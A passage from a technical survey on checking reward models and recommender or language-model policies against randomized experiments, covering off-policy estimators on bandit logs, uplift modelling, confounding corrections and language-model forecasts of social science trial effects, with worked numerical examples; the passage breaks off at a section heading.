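Most of these logs leave out the content that people reacted to. A language model can't judge a dress from its price band and a code for its brand. The Open Bandit and Criteo logs can therefore test reward models trained on such features, but not models that need descriptions or pictures. KuaiRand has captions, although Jung and An found that captions alone predicted watch time barely better than guessing.

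For a given number of impressions, having more options provides more pairs to compare but makes the estimate for each option less precise. In the uniform part of the Open Bandit log, each of the 80 items in the full range has about 17,000 impressions and 60 clicks, so its click rate has a standard error of about 0.045 percentage points, or 13% of the average rate. These items form 3,160 pairs on which to test a reward signal's ranking, but the pairs reuse the same 80 click rates and come from one week at one shop. KuaiRand has nearly a hundred times as many options but only about 156 random showings per video. For a reaction that 2% of viewers give, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points. Replaying a policy that chose freely among all 7,583 videos would keep only about 156 events.

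Systems that show several items at once create a further problem. The Open Bandit log records each of three positions as a separate choice, on the assumption that clicks on an item don't depend on the items shown with it. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be false, because an attractive item can draw clicks away from the one beside it.

The alternative is to treat the whole set of items as one option, but the probabilities then become tiny because they multiply. In the Criteo log, the average of 1 / p is 12 for banners with one product and 3.5 billion for banners with six. Lefortier and colleagues check for this problem by averaging a new policy's weights. The average should be 1, because the expected weight in each situation is the sum of the new policy's probabilities. For a policy that chooses uniformly, the weights averaged 0.98 on one-product banners but only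 0.51 on six-product banners, with a 99% margin of 0.07. The banners that would have had enormous weights were too rare to appear in the log. The usual confidence intervals don't reveal this problem, so Lefortier and colleagues tested learned policies only on the one-product banners.

Even there, the largest value of 1 / p is 536,000. If the new policy were certain to choose the same product, a click on that impression would count as much as about half of all the clicks on one-product banners. The log also contains only a random tenth of the impressions without a click. Counting each of these once instead of ten times makes the click rate almost ten times too high.

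The logs record short-term outcomes, such as a click, a few seconds of viewing, or a practice session within two hours of a reminder. KuaiRand records 12 reactions, including likes and "hate", so researchers can at least check whether a policy that does better on one reaction does worse on another. But Gao and colleagues kept only the 27,285 users, out of more than 200,000, who had seen at least ten random videos, so the results describe people who use the app a lot.

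### Predicting clicks and choosing well

Lefortier and colleagues trained several policies on the one-product banners, using the same features and the same kind of linear score but different training objectives. One policy was an ordinary reward model that predicted whether each product would get a click and chose the product with the highest prediction. The others were trained using the assignment probabilities to maximise their own estimated click rate. The table gives weighted estimates of click rates on a held-out part of the log.

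| Policy | Clicks per 10,000 impressions (99% margin) |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 44.7 (± 2.1) |
| Criteo's logging system | 53.5 (± 0.2) |
| Click prediction | 48.4 (± 3.3) |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 54.1 (± 2.5) |
| Doubly robust | 57.4 (± 14.0) |
| POEM, which also penalises noisy estimates | 58.0 (± 3.4) |

The click-prediction policy would have got about 10% fewer clicks than the system whose log it learned from, probably partly because training for prediction rewards accuracy on the products that the system showed most often. A policy that picks the highest prediction tends to pick products whose click rates the model overestimates, usually ones with little data. Lefortier and colleagues don't report how accurate the click predictions were and did little tuning, so a better reward model might have done as well as the logged system. Still, the comparison shows that training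 a model to predict clicks can produce a worse policy than using the same data to train a policy directly to choose products.

Saito and colleagues measured both a reward model's accuracy and its error in estimating a policy's value. They trained the model on the uniform part of the Open Bandit log and used it to estimate the click rate of Thompson sampling. For the full range of items, the model predicted clicks fairly well, with a cross-entropy (a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities) 30% lower than that of always predicting the average rate. But its estimate of the click rate was typically off by 0.15 percentage points, when the true rate was 0.50%. Inverse propensity weighting, which uses no reward model, was off by 0.05 percentage points.

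For women's items, the model's direct estimate was more accurate than weighting this time, off by 0.06 points compared with 0.16, even though the model cut cross-entropy by 26%, slightly less than before. Accuracy at predicting clicks therefore gave little indication of whether the model's estimate for a new policy could be trusted.

The more accurate reward model still gave a better estimate when two were compared on the same task. Saito and colleagues also estimated the uniform policy's click rate of 0.35% from the Thompson sampling log. With the more accurate model, the doubly robust estimate was off by 0.05 percentage points, about the same as weighting alone. With the less accurate one, it was off by 0.23 points, far worse than weighting alone. "Doubly robust" refers to bias, so the estimate can still be very noisy when bad predictions are multiplied by large weights.

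In that task, when the log grew from 10,000 to 300,000 records, the typical error of weighting fell from 0.19 to 0.05 points, while that of the direct method rose from 0.08 to 0.10. An evaluator with a small log may do better by relying on the reward model, but with a large log the model's bias becomes the main problem.

### Two-arm trials

The simplest log of this kind comes from a trial with two versions, where everyone has the same probability p of getting the new one. To estimate the value of always showing the new version, an analyst weights each outcome by 1 / p for people who got it and by 0 for everyone else. Self-normalizing, which means dividing the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights, then gives the mean outcome of the people who got the new version. Doing the same for the old version and subtracting gives the ordinary difference in mean outcomes between the two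 groups.

Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, uses this connection to make tests of two recommenders more precise. If both would show the same item, the outcome adds noise but says nothing about which recommender is better. Jeunen's method therefore weights each record by

[π₁(a|x) − π₀(a|x)] / p(a|x)

where π₁ and π₀ are the two recommenders and p is the overall chance that the test showed the item. The weight is zero wherever the recommenders agree completely. If each always makes a fixed choice, they agree in 90% of situations and the noise is similar everywhere, the test needs only about a tenth of the usual traffic. Two reward signals that rank most options alike are a natural use for this method.

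Marketing researchers use two-arm trials to test predictions about which people an intervention will affect most. They call the predicted effect uplift. In these tests, the output stays the same and the model ranks people by uplift.

The largest public dataset for this is Criteo's uplift data. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2022, revised December 2026) describes version 2.1, which covers 13,979,592 users with 12 anonymized features each. Criteo assigned 85% of them to receive ads, and 4.85% of these visited the advertiser's site, compared with 3.82% of the rest. Only 3.6% of the assigned users saw an ad, so the difference measures the effect of assignment. The licence forbids commercial use.

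The data combine several trials, and users could get one of a handful of ads, so the effect isn't specific to any one ad. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) adds that Criteo corrected biases introduced by combining the trials. Ads raised visits by 68.7% in the original release and 27.0% in the corrected one, while the increase in purchases or similar conversions went from 37.2% to 59.4%. Benchmark results from the two releases are therefore not comparable.

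A smaller and older dataset comes from an email campaign that Kevin Hillstrom published in 2008. According to *Uplift Regression* (2019), the campaign randomly divided 64,000 recent customers into three equal groups. One group got an email about men's merchandise, another got an email about women's merchandise, and the third got no email. The data record the customers' visits, purchases and spending over the next two weeks. *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (2020) gives a visit rate of 15.1% for the women's email, 4.5 points above the rate for no email. With about 21,000 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.3 points. This is precise enough for estimating the average effect, but small subgroups contain little data for comparisons.

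### Testing effects that nobody can observe

As with headlines, nobody can observe the effect of an ad or email on a particular person. Even a precise group average isn't enough to work out how many people the ads brought in. Suppose 15% of a group visit a site if they get ads and 10% visit if they don't. The 5-point effect is the share of people the ads bring in minus the share they put off. The ads may have brought in 5% and put off nobody, or brought in 15% and put off all of the 10% who would otherwise have come. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) calculates lower and upper limits on the share brought in for the Criteo data. Among users with a predicted effect above 4.8 points, that share is between 5.4% and 36.6%, with 90% confidence.

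Analysts therefore test predicted effects on groups, applying the binning method described earlier to people whose data was not used in training. For example, a shop might sort its customers by predicted effect into four equal groups, then give a discount to a random half of all its customers.

| Group | Predicted effect | Buy with discount | Buy without | Observed effect | Extra purchases per 1,000 customers, treating this group and those above | Same number treated at random |
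|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points | 14% | 8% | 6 points | 15 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8 points | 10% | 6% | 4 points | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 points | 7% | 5% | 2 points | 30 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 0 points | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 30 | 30 |

An uplift curve plots the extra purchases against the share of customers treated. The Qini coefficient, in its basic form, is the area between this curve and the line for random treatment. Joining the points with straight lines gives a coefficient of 0.25 × (7.5 + 10 + 7.5) = 6.25 extra purchases per 1,000 customers. A score that ranks people no better than chance has a coefficient of about zero. Software packages scale the coefficient differently, and some multiply each point on the curve by the number of treated people, so their figures may not be comparable.

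The Qini coefficient tests only the order of the predictions. The predictions in the table are all twice as large as the observed effects, and halving them would not change the coefficient. Grouped calibration shows the error as a slope of 0.5. If the discount pays for itself only where it raises purchases by at least 5 points, a shop that trusted the predictions would send it to groups 1 and 2 and lose money on group 2.

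A model that perfectly predicts purchases without the discount would rank the customers badly. It would put group 4 first, even though the discount doesn't change how often those customers buy. Its Qini coefficient would be −1.25, which is worse than choosing customers at random.

Something similar happens in the Criteo data. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million users who were shown no ads to predict who would visit the site anyway. They ranked users by these predictions and by effect estimates from experiments of different sizes, then measured how many extra visits each ranking would bring. The effect estimates below come from the X-learner, the best of their three methods. The random row follows from the average effect of 1.07 points in their test data.

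| How to rank users | Extra visits per 1,000 users, treating the top 1% | Treating the top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.11 | 5.35 |
| Highest predicted chance of visiting anyway | 0.29 | 10.23 |
| Predicted chance closest to 50% | 0.61 | 10.23 |
| Estimated effect, 1,000 treated users in the experiment | 0.66 | 8.48 |
| Estimated effect, 1 million treated users | 1.73 | 10.14 |

For a campaign aimed at the top 1% of users, ranking them by their predicted chance of visiting produced a sixth of the extra visits achievable with data from the large experiment. The users ranked highest would have visited anyway. Ads had the largest effect on users with a 40% to 50% chance of visiting, and almost no effect on those above 70%. Ranking users by how close their predicted chance was to 50% doubled the number of extra visits, using the same predictions and no experimental data.

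For a campaign that reaches half of all users, the same visit predictions did as well as the best effect estimates. Most users almost never visit the site, with or without ads, so the ranking only needs to keep those people out of the top half. Effect estimates from an experiment with 1,000 treated users were too noisy to match the visit predictions.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (Singh, 2026) uses the same data and reports that the 20% of users with the highest estimated effects account for 77.7% of the extra conversions, 3.9 times as many as random targeting would reach. A model that only predicts who converts might come close to this, since in the results above, the half of users with the highest predicted visits accounts for about 96% of the extra visits.

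Researchers can also choose the wrong model because of the measure they use. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) compared 12 ways of estimating effects across several datasets. One of these, IHDP, combines real data on infants with simulated outcomes, so every individual effect is known. Across 100 simulated versions, the correlation between a model's rank on the Qini coefficient and its rank on accuracy was 0.07 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.16). The Qini coefficient was better for the more accurate of two models 52% of the time, compared with 73% for the area under a curve of differences between group means. Li could not fully explain this gap. The Qini coefficient was designed for yes-or-no outcomes and the outcome in IHDP is continuous, but Li did not find the same gap on two other datasets with continuous outcomes.

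Li found a different problem in data from a randomized job-training programme, where the policy was to offer training to everyone with a positive predicted effect. Choosing a model by its Qini coefficient or similar ranking measures was no better than choosing one at random, and the resulting policies did 14% to 15% worse than when the model was chosen directly by policy results. A model can rank people well but have the wrong cut-off between positive and negative effects, so the policy offers training to people it won't help. Calibrating the cut-off removed 81% of the loss from choosing by Qini. The problem disappeared when the programme could treat only a fixed share of people, because such a policy depends only on the ranking.

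## Do reward models trained on ordinary usage data agree with experiments?

Most usage logs have no assignment probabilities. An editor chose the headline, a user chose the chatbot, or a system chose the ad by an unrecorded rule. An evaluator needs a randomized result for the same population and outcome to check whether a reward model trained on such a log has learned real effects. The evaluator trains the model on the log, calculates the effect it implies, and compares that effect with the experimental result.

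In the comparisons below, estimates from logs capture at best part of the real effect and often get its size badly wrong. Researchers have proposed several corrections for language models but have tested them mostly on simulated outcomes, altered labels or the judgments of another language model.

### From job training to advertising

The economist Robert LaLonde introduced this kind of comparison in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). In the 1970s, a US programme had randomly offered jobs to disadvantaged workers. It raised men's 1978 earnings by an average of $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, as an evaluator without an experiment might. These men were much better off, so the programme appeared to lower earnings by $15,578 with one survey and by $8,870 with the other. Statistical adjustments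 gave widely varying estimates, and the usual checks did not reliably identify which were close to the experimental result.

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, got much closer to the experimental result by matching men whose recorded characteristics gave them similar chances of being in the programme. Their main estimates were between about $1,500 and $1,800, against an experimental effect of $1,794. The experimental effect was twice LaLonde's because they used only 445 of the 722 men so that they could include earnings from 1974. Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that matching did much worse on the full sample and that its results depended heavily on the choice of variables. Dehejia replied that analysts must rebuild and check the matching model for each sample. Such checks can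 detect remaining differences between the matched groups only in characteristics that were recorded.

Advertising provides a larger test, with data closer to a recommender's log. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) used 15 experiments at Facebook and found that observational methods often failed to reproduce the experimental effect. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) extended the comparison to 663 experiments. It used matching and double machine learning, which predicts both who sees an ad and who responds, to adjust for more than 5,000 recorded features of each user. The table gives the median percentage increase that each method attributed to the ads.

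| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Ad systems select people who are likely to respond, and even this many features did not fully account for that selection. A reward model trained on the same log would have the same problem.

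### Cutting a biased log out of a trial

LaLonde needed an outside survey to compare with the trial. *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods for Observational Causal Inference* (Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen, 2021) describes how to make a biased sample from a trial's own data.

In an invented headline test, 1,000 desktop readers and 1,000 phone readers get a new or old headline by coin flip. The new headline lowers the click rate from 20% to 16% on desktops and leaves it at 10% on phones, so its average effect is −2 points. The evaluator then takes these steps:

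1. Choose a characteristic recorded before readers saw the headline, here the device.
2. Decide how it should influence the headline in the biased log, say an 80% chance of the new one on desktops and 20% on phones.
3. Draw a headline for each reader with those chances.
4. Keep the reader if the draw matches the headline the trial assigned.

On average, this keeps 400 desktop readers with the new headline and 100 with the old one. On phones, it keeps 100 with the new headline and 400 with the old one. The new headline's click rate in this log is (400 × 16 + 100 × 10) / 500 = 14.8%, and the old one's is (100 × 20 + 400 × 10) / 500 = 12%. The log therefore shows a gain of 2.8 points, while the trial showed a loss of 2 points. Comparing the headlines within each device and averaging the results recovers the 2-point loss, so the evaluator can test whether a correction method also recovers it.

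These steps can change the right answer if the trial did not split readers evenly. Suppose 80% of readers got the new headline. The same procedure now keeps 680 desktop readers and 320 phone readers, whose average effect is 0.68 × (−4) = −2.72 points. A perfect correction would appear to be wrong by 0.72 points. Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023) solve this in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation* by keeping each reader with a probability proportional to

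chance of the assigned headline in the biased log / chance of that headline in the trial

Dividing each ratio by the largest one, which is 4 here, gives the probability of keeping a reader.

| Readers | In the trial | Kept by matching draws | Ratio | Kept by rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, new headline | 800 | 640 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 | 200 |
| Desktop, old headline | 200 | 40 | 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 | 50 |
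| Phone, new headline | 800 | 160 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 50 |
| Phone, old headline | 200 | 160 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 200 |

Rejection sampling keeps 250 readers of each kind, so the true effect is still −2 points. But it discards three quarters of the data, which makes every estimate noisier. If the chosen probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, some combinations of device and headline may disappear from the log.

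The evaluator also knows what the confounder is, because they added it. Giving a method the device column tests whether it can adjust for a recorded confounder, and deleting the column measures how much worse it does when the confounder is unrecorded. Neither test can show which confounders are in a company's real log. Still, the outcomes come from real people, which can affect how well methods perform. Gentzel and colleagues compared seven methods on 37 datasets and found that performance differed notably between data from trials, simulators and other sources.

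### One headline from each test

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) simulates ordinary usage data by keeping one random headline from each test in the Upworthy training data, as if the site had never tried another. A model built on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, learned to predict the click rates of these single headlines. Another version learned from pairs of headlines whose click rates had differed significantly in the same test.

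Both models then ranked 8,387 significant pairs from other tests. The model trained on single headlines had an AUC of 0.74, and the one trained on pairs had an AUC of 0.82. AUC measures how well a model ranks, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. If the gaps between scores follow a normal distribution, the models ranked about 68% and 74% of pairs correctly.

A record without any comparisons therefore contained much of the useful information. Some of the difference may reflect the amount of data, because the first model had only about 26% as many headlines to learn from. But this was an easy version of the problem, because Loghmani kept headlines at random, while an editor's log would contain the ones the editor chose. Differences between stories and months could still mislead the model, but its input included the date and a summary of the article, which may have helped it allow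 for them. A harder test would keep question headlines more often for some subjects than for others, as the editor did in the invented example at the start. The filtering steps also did not remove the months with suspect randomization.

Loghmani used a penalty to keep the model's weights small. A penalty of 18,000 gave the best predictions of click rates for held-out single headlines, but 50,000 gave the best ranking of headlines in experiments. With the smaller penalty, the model's predictions followed monthly swings in click rates more closely, which doesn't help in choosing between two headlines for the same story. A company with only usage logs would probably choose the smaller penalty and have no way to discover its mistake.

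In another experiment, Loghmani used answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Answers posted there on Mondays get more votes than those posted on Fridays. Questions show the same pattern, so the likely cause is that more people visit the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer after people had voted, so the greeting's true effect on votes was zero.

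A small language model first learned to imitate the answers, then learned from pairs to prefer the answer with more votes. The share of its outputs containing "Happy" rose from 13.7% after the first stage to 21.2% after the second, and the share containing "Monday" rose from 9.1% to 11.8%. In the training data, answers from a Monday won only slightly more often than they lost against answers from other days (958 wins and 887 losses). If the pairs were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. Preference training may therefore amplify accidental patterns as well as confounded ones.

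### Subtracting a recorded confounder

Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that

outcome = effect of the text and other features + effect of the recorded confounders + noise

It estimates the second term, subtracts it from each outcome and trains the reward model on what remains. Loghmani tested this on simulated outcomes, because in the real data it was unclear whether a variable such as the month was purely a confounder. The simulation used real sports headlines and calculated each one's performance as

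y = s + 0.1p + noise

Here s is how positive the headline's sentiment is, and p is the popularity of its subject. In the harder of two versions, popularity was

p = region − 10.5s + noise

where region is 1 for West Coast teams, 2 for central teams and 3 for East Coast teams. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = s + 0.1 × region − 1.05s + noise = −0.05s + 0.1 × region + noise

A positive headline is supposed to improve performance, but the log shows a slight loss.

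The correction has to estimate the 0.1 in the first equation. Loghmani used an instrumental variable, something that changes the confounder and is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. In this simulation, region could serve as one if sentiment did not differ between regions. East Coast teams would then average 2 points higher in popularity and 0.2 higher in performance than West Coast teams, so the estimate would be 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. The table applies the correction to two invented headlines about an East Coast team, without the noise.

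| Headline | Sentiment s | Popularity p | Observed y | Corrected y − 0.1p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.9 | −6.45 | 0.255 | 0.9 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.275 | 0.5 |

The neutral headline has the better observed result, but the correction reverses the order. In Loghmani's simulation, the corrected reward model's scores on new headlines correlated with sentiment at 0.80, compared with −0.06 for the uncorrected model. Two ways of giving the model popularity as an extra input did not help, with correlations of −0.31 and −0.36. A language model trained on the corrected rewards wrote headlines with an average sentiment of 0.85, compared with 0.49 when trained on the uncorrected rewards and 0.92 when trained on sentiment itself.

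The correction works only because the confounder was recorded. Suppose a second influence, q, is related to sentiment and performance in the same way as popularity but is missing from the log. It adds another −1.05s to the observed outcome. Even after a perfect correction for popularity, the remaining slope is 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so the cheerful headline again looks slightly worse.

The simulation also assumes that popularity is a confounder, which a company would have to check for itself. In Loghmani's explanation, sad events both attract readers and lead to sad headlines, so the effect of popularity should be removed. But the equation calculates popularity from the headline's own sentiment. If a gloomy headline itself made the story popular, popularity would be part of the headline's effect. The true effect of positive sentiment would then be −0.05, so the uncorrected estimate would be right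 and the correction would introduce the error. Both explanations produce the same log, but a company could distinguish them by randomly assigning readers one of two headlines for the same story.

Loghmani acknowledges that the method relies on two strong assumptions: the noise is unrelated to the recorded variables, and the effects of the text and the confounders are additive. Loghmani is working on a version with weaker assumptions and says that completely removing confounding from text is still an open problem.

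### Votes, clicks and missing feedback

Most chatbot users also leave no feedback, which makes the logs harder to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the study of Love Reactions, labelled every answer without a reaction as a negative example. But *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that a user who doesn't click on or copy an answer doesn't necessarily dislike it. The Love Reaction model, which its developers also intended as an offline check on changes to the chatbot, still predicted the direction of the effect correctly in the randomized test described earlier. However, that test covered only a few versions of one chatbot, and its outcome was the same reaction the model had learned to predict.

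To address missing feedback, *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a user will leave feedback on a given response and gives more weight to feedback that was unlikely. It also models errors in the feedback. The method has to estimate the probability of leaving feedback because a company doesn't set it the way it sets the assignment probabilities in an advertising log.

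Correcting for who votes is difficult, as an invented example shows. Of 100 people who read an answer, 60 are satisfied and 40 are not. If 5% of the satisfied people vote it up and 20% of the others vote it down, the log has 3 up votes and 8 down votes, so 27% are positive. Weighting the up votes by 1 / 0.05 and the down votes by 1 / 0.20 recovers the true 60%, but those two rates can't be worked out from the votes alone. A weight based only on the response would leave the estimate at 27%, because all 11 votes are on the same answer and would get the same weight.

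Wang and colleagues report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. These safety benchmarks test how well a model handles harmful requests, not whether users randomly assigned the new chatbot would be more satisfied with it.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar focus more on how developers collect preference data. A user's goals can influence both the question they ask and how they judge the answer, so a reward model may fail when someone with different goals asks the same question. They illustrate such failures with preference data, but have no randomized behavioural outcome to check against. They recommend targeted interventions during data collection.

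Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, object that this work offers no concrete correction that would scale. Their own method averages preferences over the values u of a recorded confounder:

P(A preferred to B) = sum over u of P(A preferred to B, given u) × P(u)

In one of their two datasets, u is whether annotators were told to look for helpfulness or harmlessness. Suppose annotators prefer an answer 80% of the time under the first instruction and 30% under the second. Weighting the two instructions equally gives a corrected preference of 55%. If 90% of similar prompts came from the helpfulness task, a model that ignored the instruction would learn a preference of 75%.

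The other dataset contains votes on Reddit, with the discussion community as the confounder. The largest of their three models agreed with 64.5% of held-out preferences, compared with 58.6% for the same model without the correction. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points for each score. More importantly, the held-out votes have the same confounding as the training votes, so higher agreement with them doesn't show that the model has removed it. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may be incomplete if important confounders are unobserved.

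### Adding a small experiment

Experimental data can correct for unrecorded confounders. *Predicting Counterfactuals from Large Historical Data and Small Randomized Trials* (Rosenfeld, Mansour and Yom-Tov, 2016) describes an early method that learns how people respond to the current version of a system from a large historical dataset, then uses a small trial to learn how the new version differs. It assumes that the models for the two versions are similar, which reduces how much it must learn from the trial. The paper tests the method on search rankings and estimates of market value. Everyone in its historical data had the same version, whereas a chatbot log may mix users who chose different models.

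Lin and colleagues developed causal preference optimization to train a language model directly on the outcomes of randomly assigned texts. The method weights each outcome by the probability that the language model would write the text, divided by the probability that the experiment showed it. A doubly robust version adds a reward model, which can be trained on confounded log data without biasing the estimate if the assignment probabilities are correct. Lin and colleagues used estimated probabilities because they found these worked better than the known ones, so the guarantee against bias does not strictly apply to their results.

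One of Lin and colleagues' datasets came from a real experiment in which people read randomly assigned texts about the Hong Kong protests and rated from 0 to 100 how much the US should support Hong Kong. To imitate confounding, they reversed the sign of every outcome and trained the reward model on the result. A language model trained on this reward model alone wrote worse texts than one trained on the original outcomes. The doubly robust method did slightly better with the reversed reward model, and they leave explaining this to future work. This test was severe but artificial, because ordinary confounding would distort some comparisons and leave others intact.

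GPT-4 judged the new texts in these comparisons. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other (0.17). Both figures are low, so neither GPT-4 nor a single annotator gives a precise measure of how persuasive a text is.

A reward model can mislead even when its training data are randomized. Training a language model on the predictions of one such reward model raised the language model's average predicted outcome from 24.8 to 25.0, but the estimate corrected with the original randomized outcomes fell from 24.5 to 22.3. Lin and colleagues give no margins of error for these estimates.

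Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine a small experiment with a simulator and a log. The experiment randomly assigns models to users and shows how people rate different outputs. The simulator is simply a way to rerun each model on stored prompts and see what it writes. The value of a model for a given prompt is then

average of the experimental rating for each output, over the outputs the model produces

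Suppose two chatbots write either short or long replies. In the experiment, short replies get an average rating of 0.8 and long ones 0.6. When rerun, chatbot A writes short replies 80% of the time and chatbot B 30%. A's value is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76, and B's is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. B might still have the higher average rating in the log if generous raters tend to choose it.

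The theorem of Jin and Syrgkanis covers only models that were in the experiment. For those, comparing the randomized groups would also give an unbiased answer. Unlike that comparison, the simulator can use ratings of similar outputs from all the models, which helps when the experiment is small. The log can reduce the error further, but the theorem holds without it. The method assumes that a model's output depends on the user only through the recorded prompt and other inputs, and that the choice of model affects the rating only through the output. It therefore excludes long conversations in which each reply depends on earlier ones.

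One of Jin and Syrgkanis's benchmarks used 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, with ratings from a language model. They sampled from these ratings to build both the log and the experiment, and measured how far the model chosen for each article fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data used to learn the ratings | 20 experimental ratings | 200 experimental ratings |
|---|---|---|
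| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| Log only (2,000 records) | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |

The log helped when the experiment was very small, but by 200 ratings the experiment alone did about as well. These differences are small and may be noise. With 20 experimental ratings, the experiment-only method scored 0.0140 in another set of runs with a larger log, which it did not use. The log alone also did well, which suggests that the constructed confounding did little harm. With a reward that distinguished more sharply between good and very good summaries, the experiment-only method had a smaller average shortfall than pooling (0.0376 versus 0.0423).

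In a second benchmark, on software bug fixes, the best method depended on how much weight the reward gave to whether the fix worked. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore recommend confirming any choice with a live randomized test. They leave for future work a comparison like LaLonde's for job training, which would pair a naturally occurring log with a randomized trial in the same setting.

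## What do social science, policy and health trials add?

Headline tests and advertising logs mostly record clicks. Social scientists, health researchers and governments have run randomized trials on more important outcomes, such as vaccination, exercise and political attitudes. Some of their collections contain dozens of interventions aimed at the same outcome. Language models rank the effects in survey experiments well but predict them to be about twice as large as they are. They do less well on trials that measure behaviour outside a survey.

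### The collections

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) is a US programme that runs researchers' survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. A typical experiment shows people different versions of a text and records their answers a few minutes later. Each experiment measures its own outcome, so evaluators have to put the effects on a common scale, usually standard deviations of the answers.

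A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same outcome and population. Katherine Milkman and colleagues published one in 2021 on getting members of a US gym chain to exercise more, and another in 2022 on text messages reminding Walmart pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. In a third, Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested short online interventions meant to reduce both hostility between Democrats and Republicans and support for undemocratic practices.

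The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected the trials of two US "nudge units", teams that test small changes to government letters, emails and forms. The nudges raised the target behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for similar nudges in academic journals. Much of that gap arises because journals prefer to publish large effects, so a signal that matched the effect sizes in published trials would overstate the effects of ordinary government nudges.

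Luke Hewitt, David Broockman and colleagues analysed a complete archive of ad tests that US campaigns ran on the survey platform Swayable in 2018 and 2020. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive did little to predict which ads worked.

| Collection | Size | Outcome | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESS | Hundreds of survey experiments | Different in each | Questionnaires and individual answers |
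| Gym megastudy | 54 programmes, 61,293 members | Weekly gym visits | Programme descriptions, anonymized individual data |
| Flu megastudy | 22 messages, 689,693 patients | Vaccination | Message texts, totals for each message |
| Democracy megastudy | 25 interventions, 32,059 people | Political attitudes | Materials and individual answers |
| Nudge units | 126 trials, 23 million people | Take-up of a programme, payment and others | Results for each trial arm |
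| Campaign ads | 146 experiments, 617 ads, over 500,000 people | Vote choice and candidate favourability | Estimated effect of each ad |

Even the largest of these trials can be too small to rank similar interventions. If the flu megastudy had divided its patients evenly among 22 messages and a control group, each group would have had about 30,000 patients. With a vaccination rate near 31%, the difference between two messages would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Two messages would therefore have to differ by more than 0.7 points to be significantly different, and the messages raised vaccination by only 2 points on average.

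### Correlation and slope

Hewitt, Ashokkumar, Ghezae and Willer ran the best-known test of language models on such data. In their working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), they gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the material from one condition of an experiment and the outcome question. They averaged the answers within each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects from 70 survey experiments, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters.

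The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high (0.90 in the working paper) for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorised results can't explain GPT-4's success.

The predicted effect sizes were much less accurate. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice the real ones. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reanalyses the released predictions for the 156 comparisons on which the original researchers had a hypothesis. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.81, but the mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of predicting zero every time.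 Multiplying the predictions by a constant estimated from other experiments increased that reduction to 66%.

These figures imply a calibration slope. Let k be the typical size of a predicted effect divided by the typical size of a real one, and treat the correlation r as if it were taken about zero. Then

squared error ÷ squared error of predicting zero = 1 − 2rk + k²

If we set this to 0.90 with r = 0.81, we get k ≈ 1.56 and a slope of r / k ≈ 0.52. When GPT-4 predicted an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, the real effect therefore averaged about 0.10. Someone using the raw predictions to plan a trial would recruit about a quarter of the participants needed, because the required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect.

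### Passing by predicting nothing

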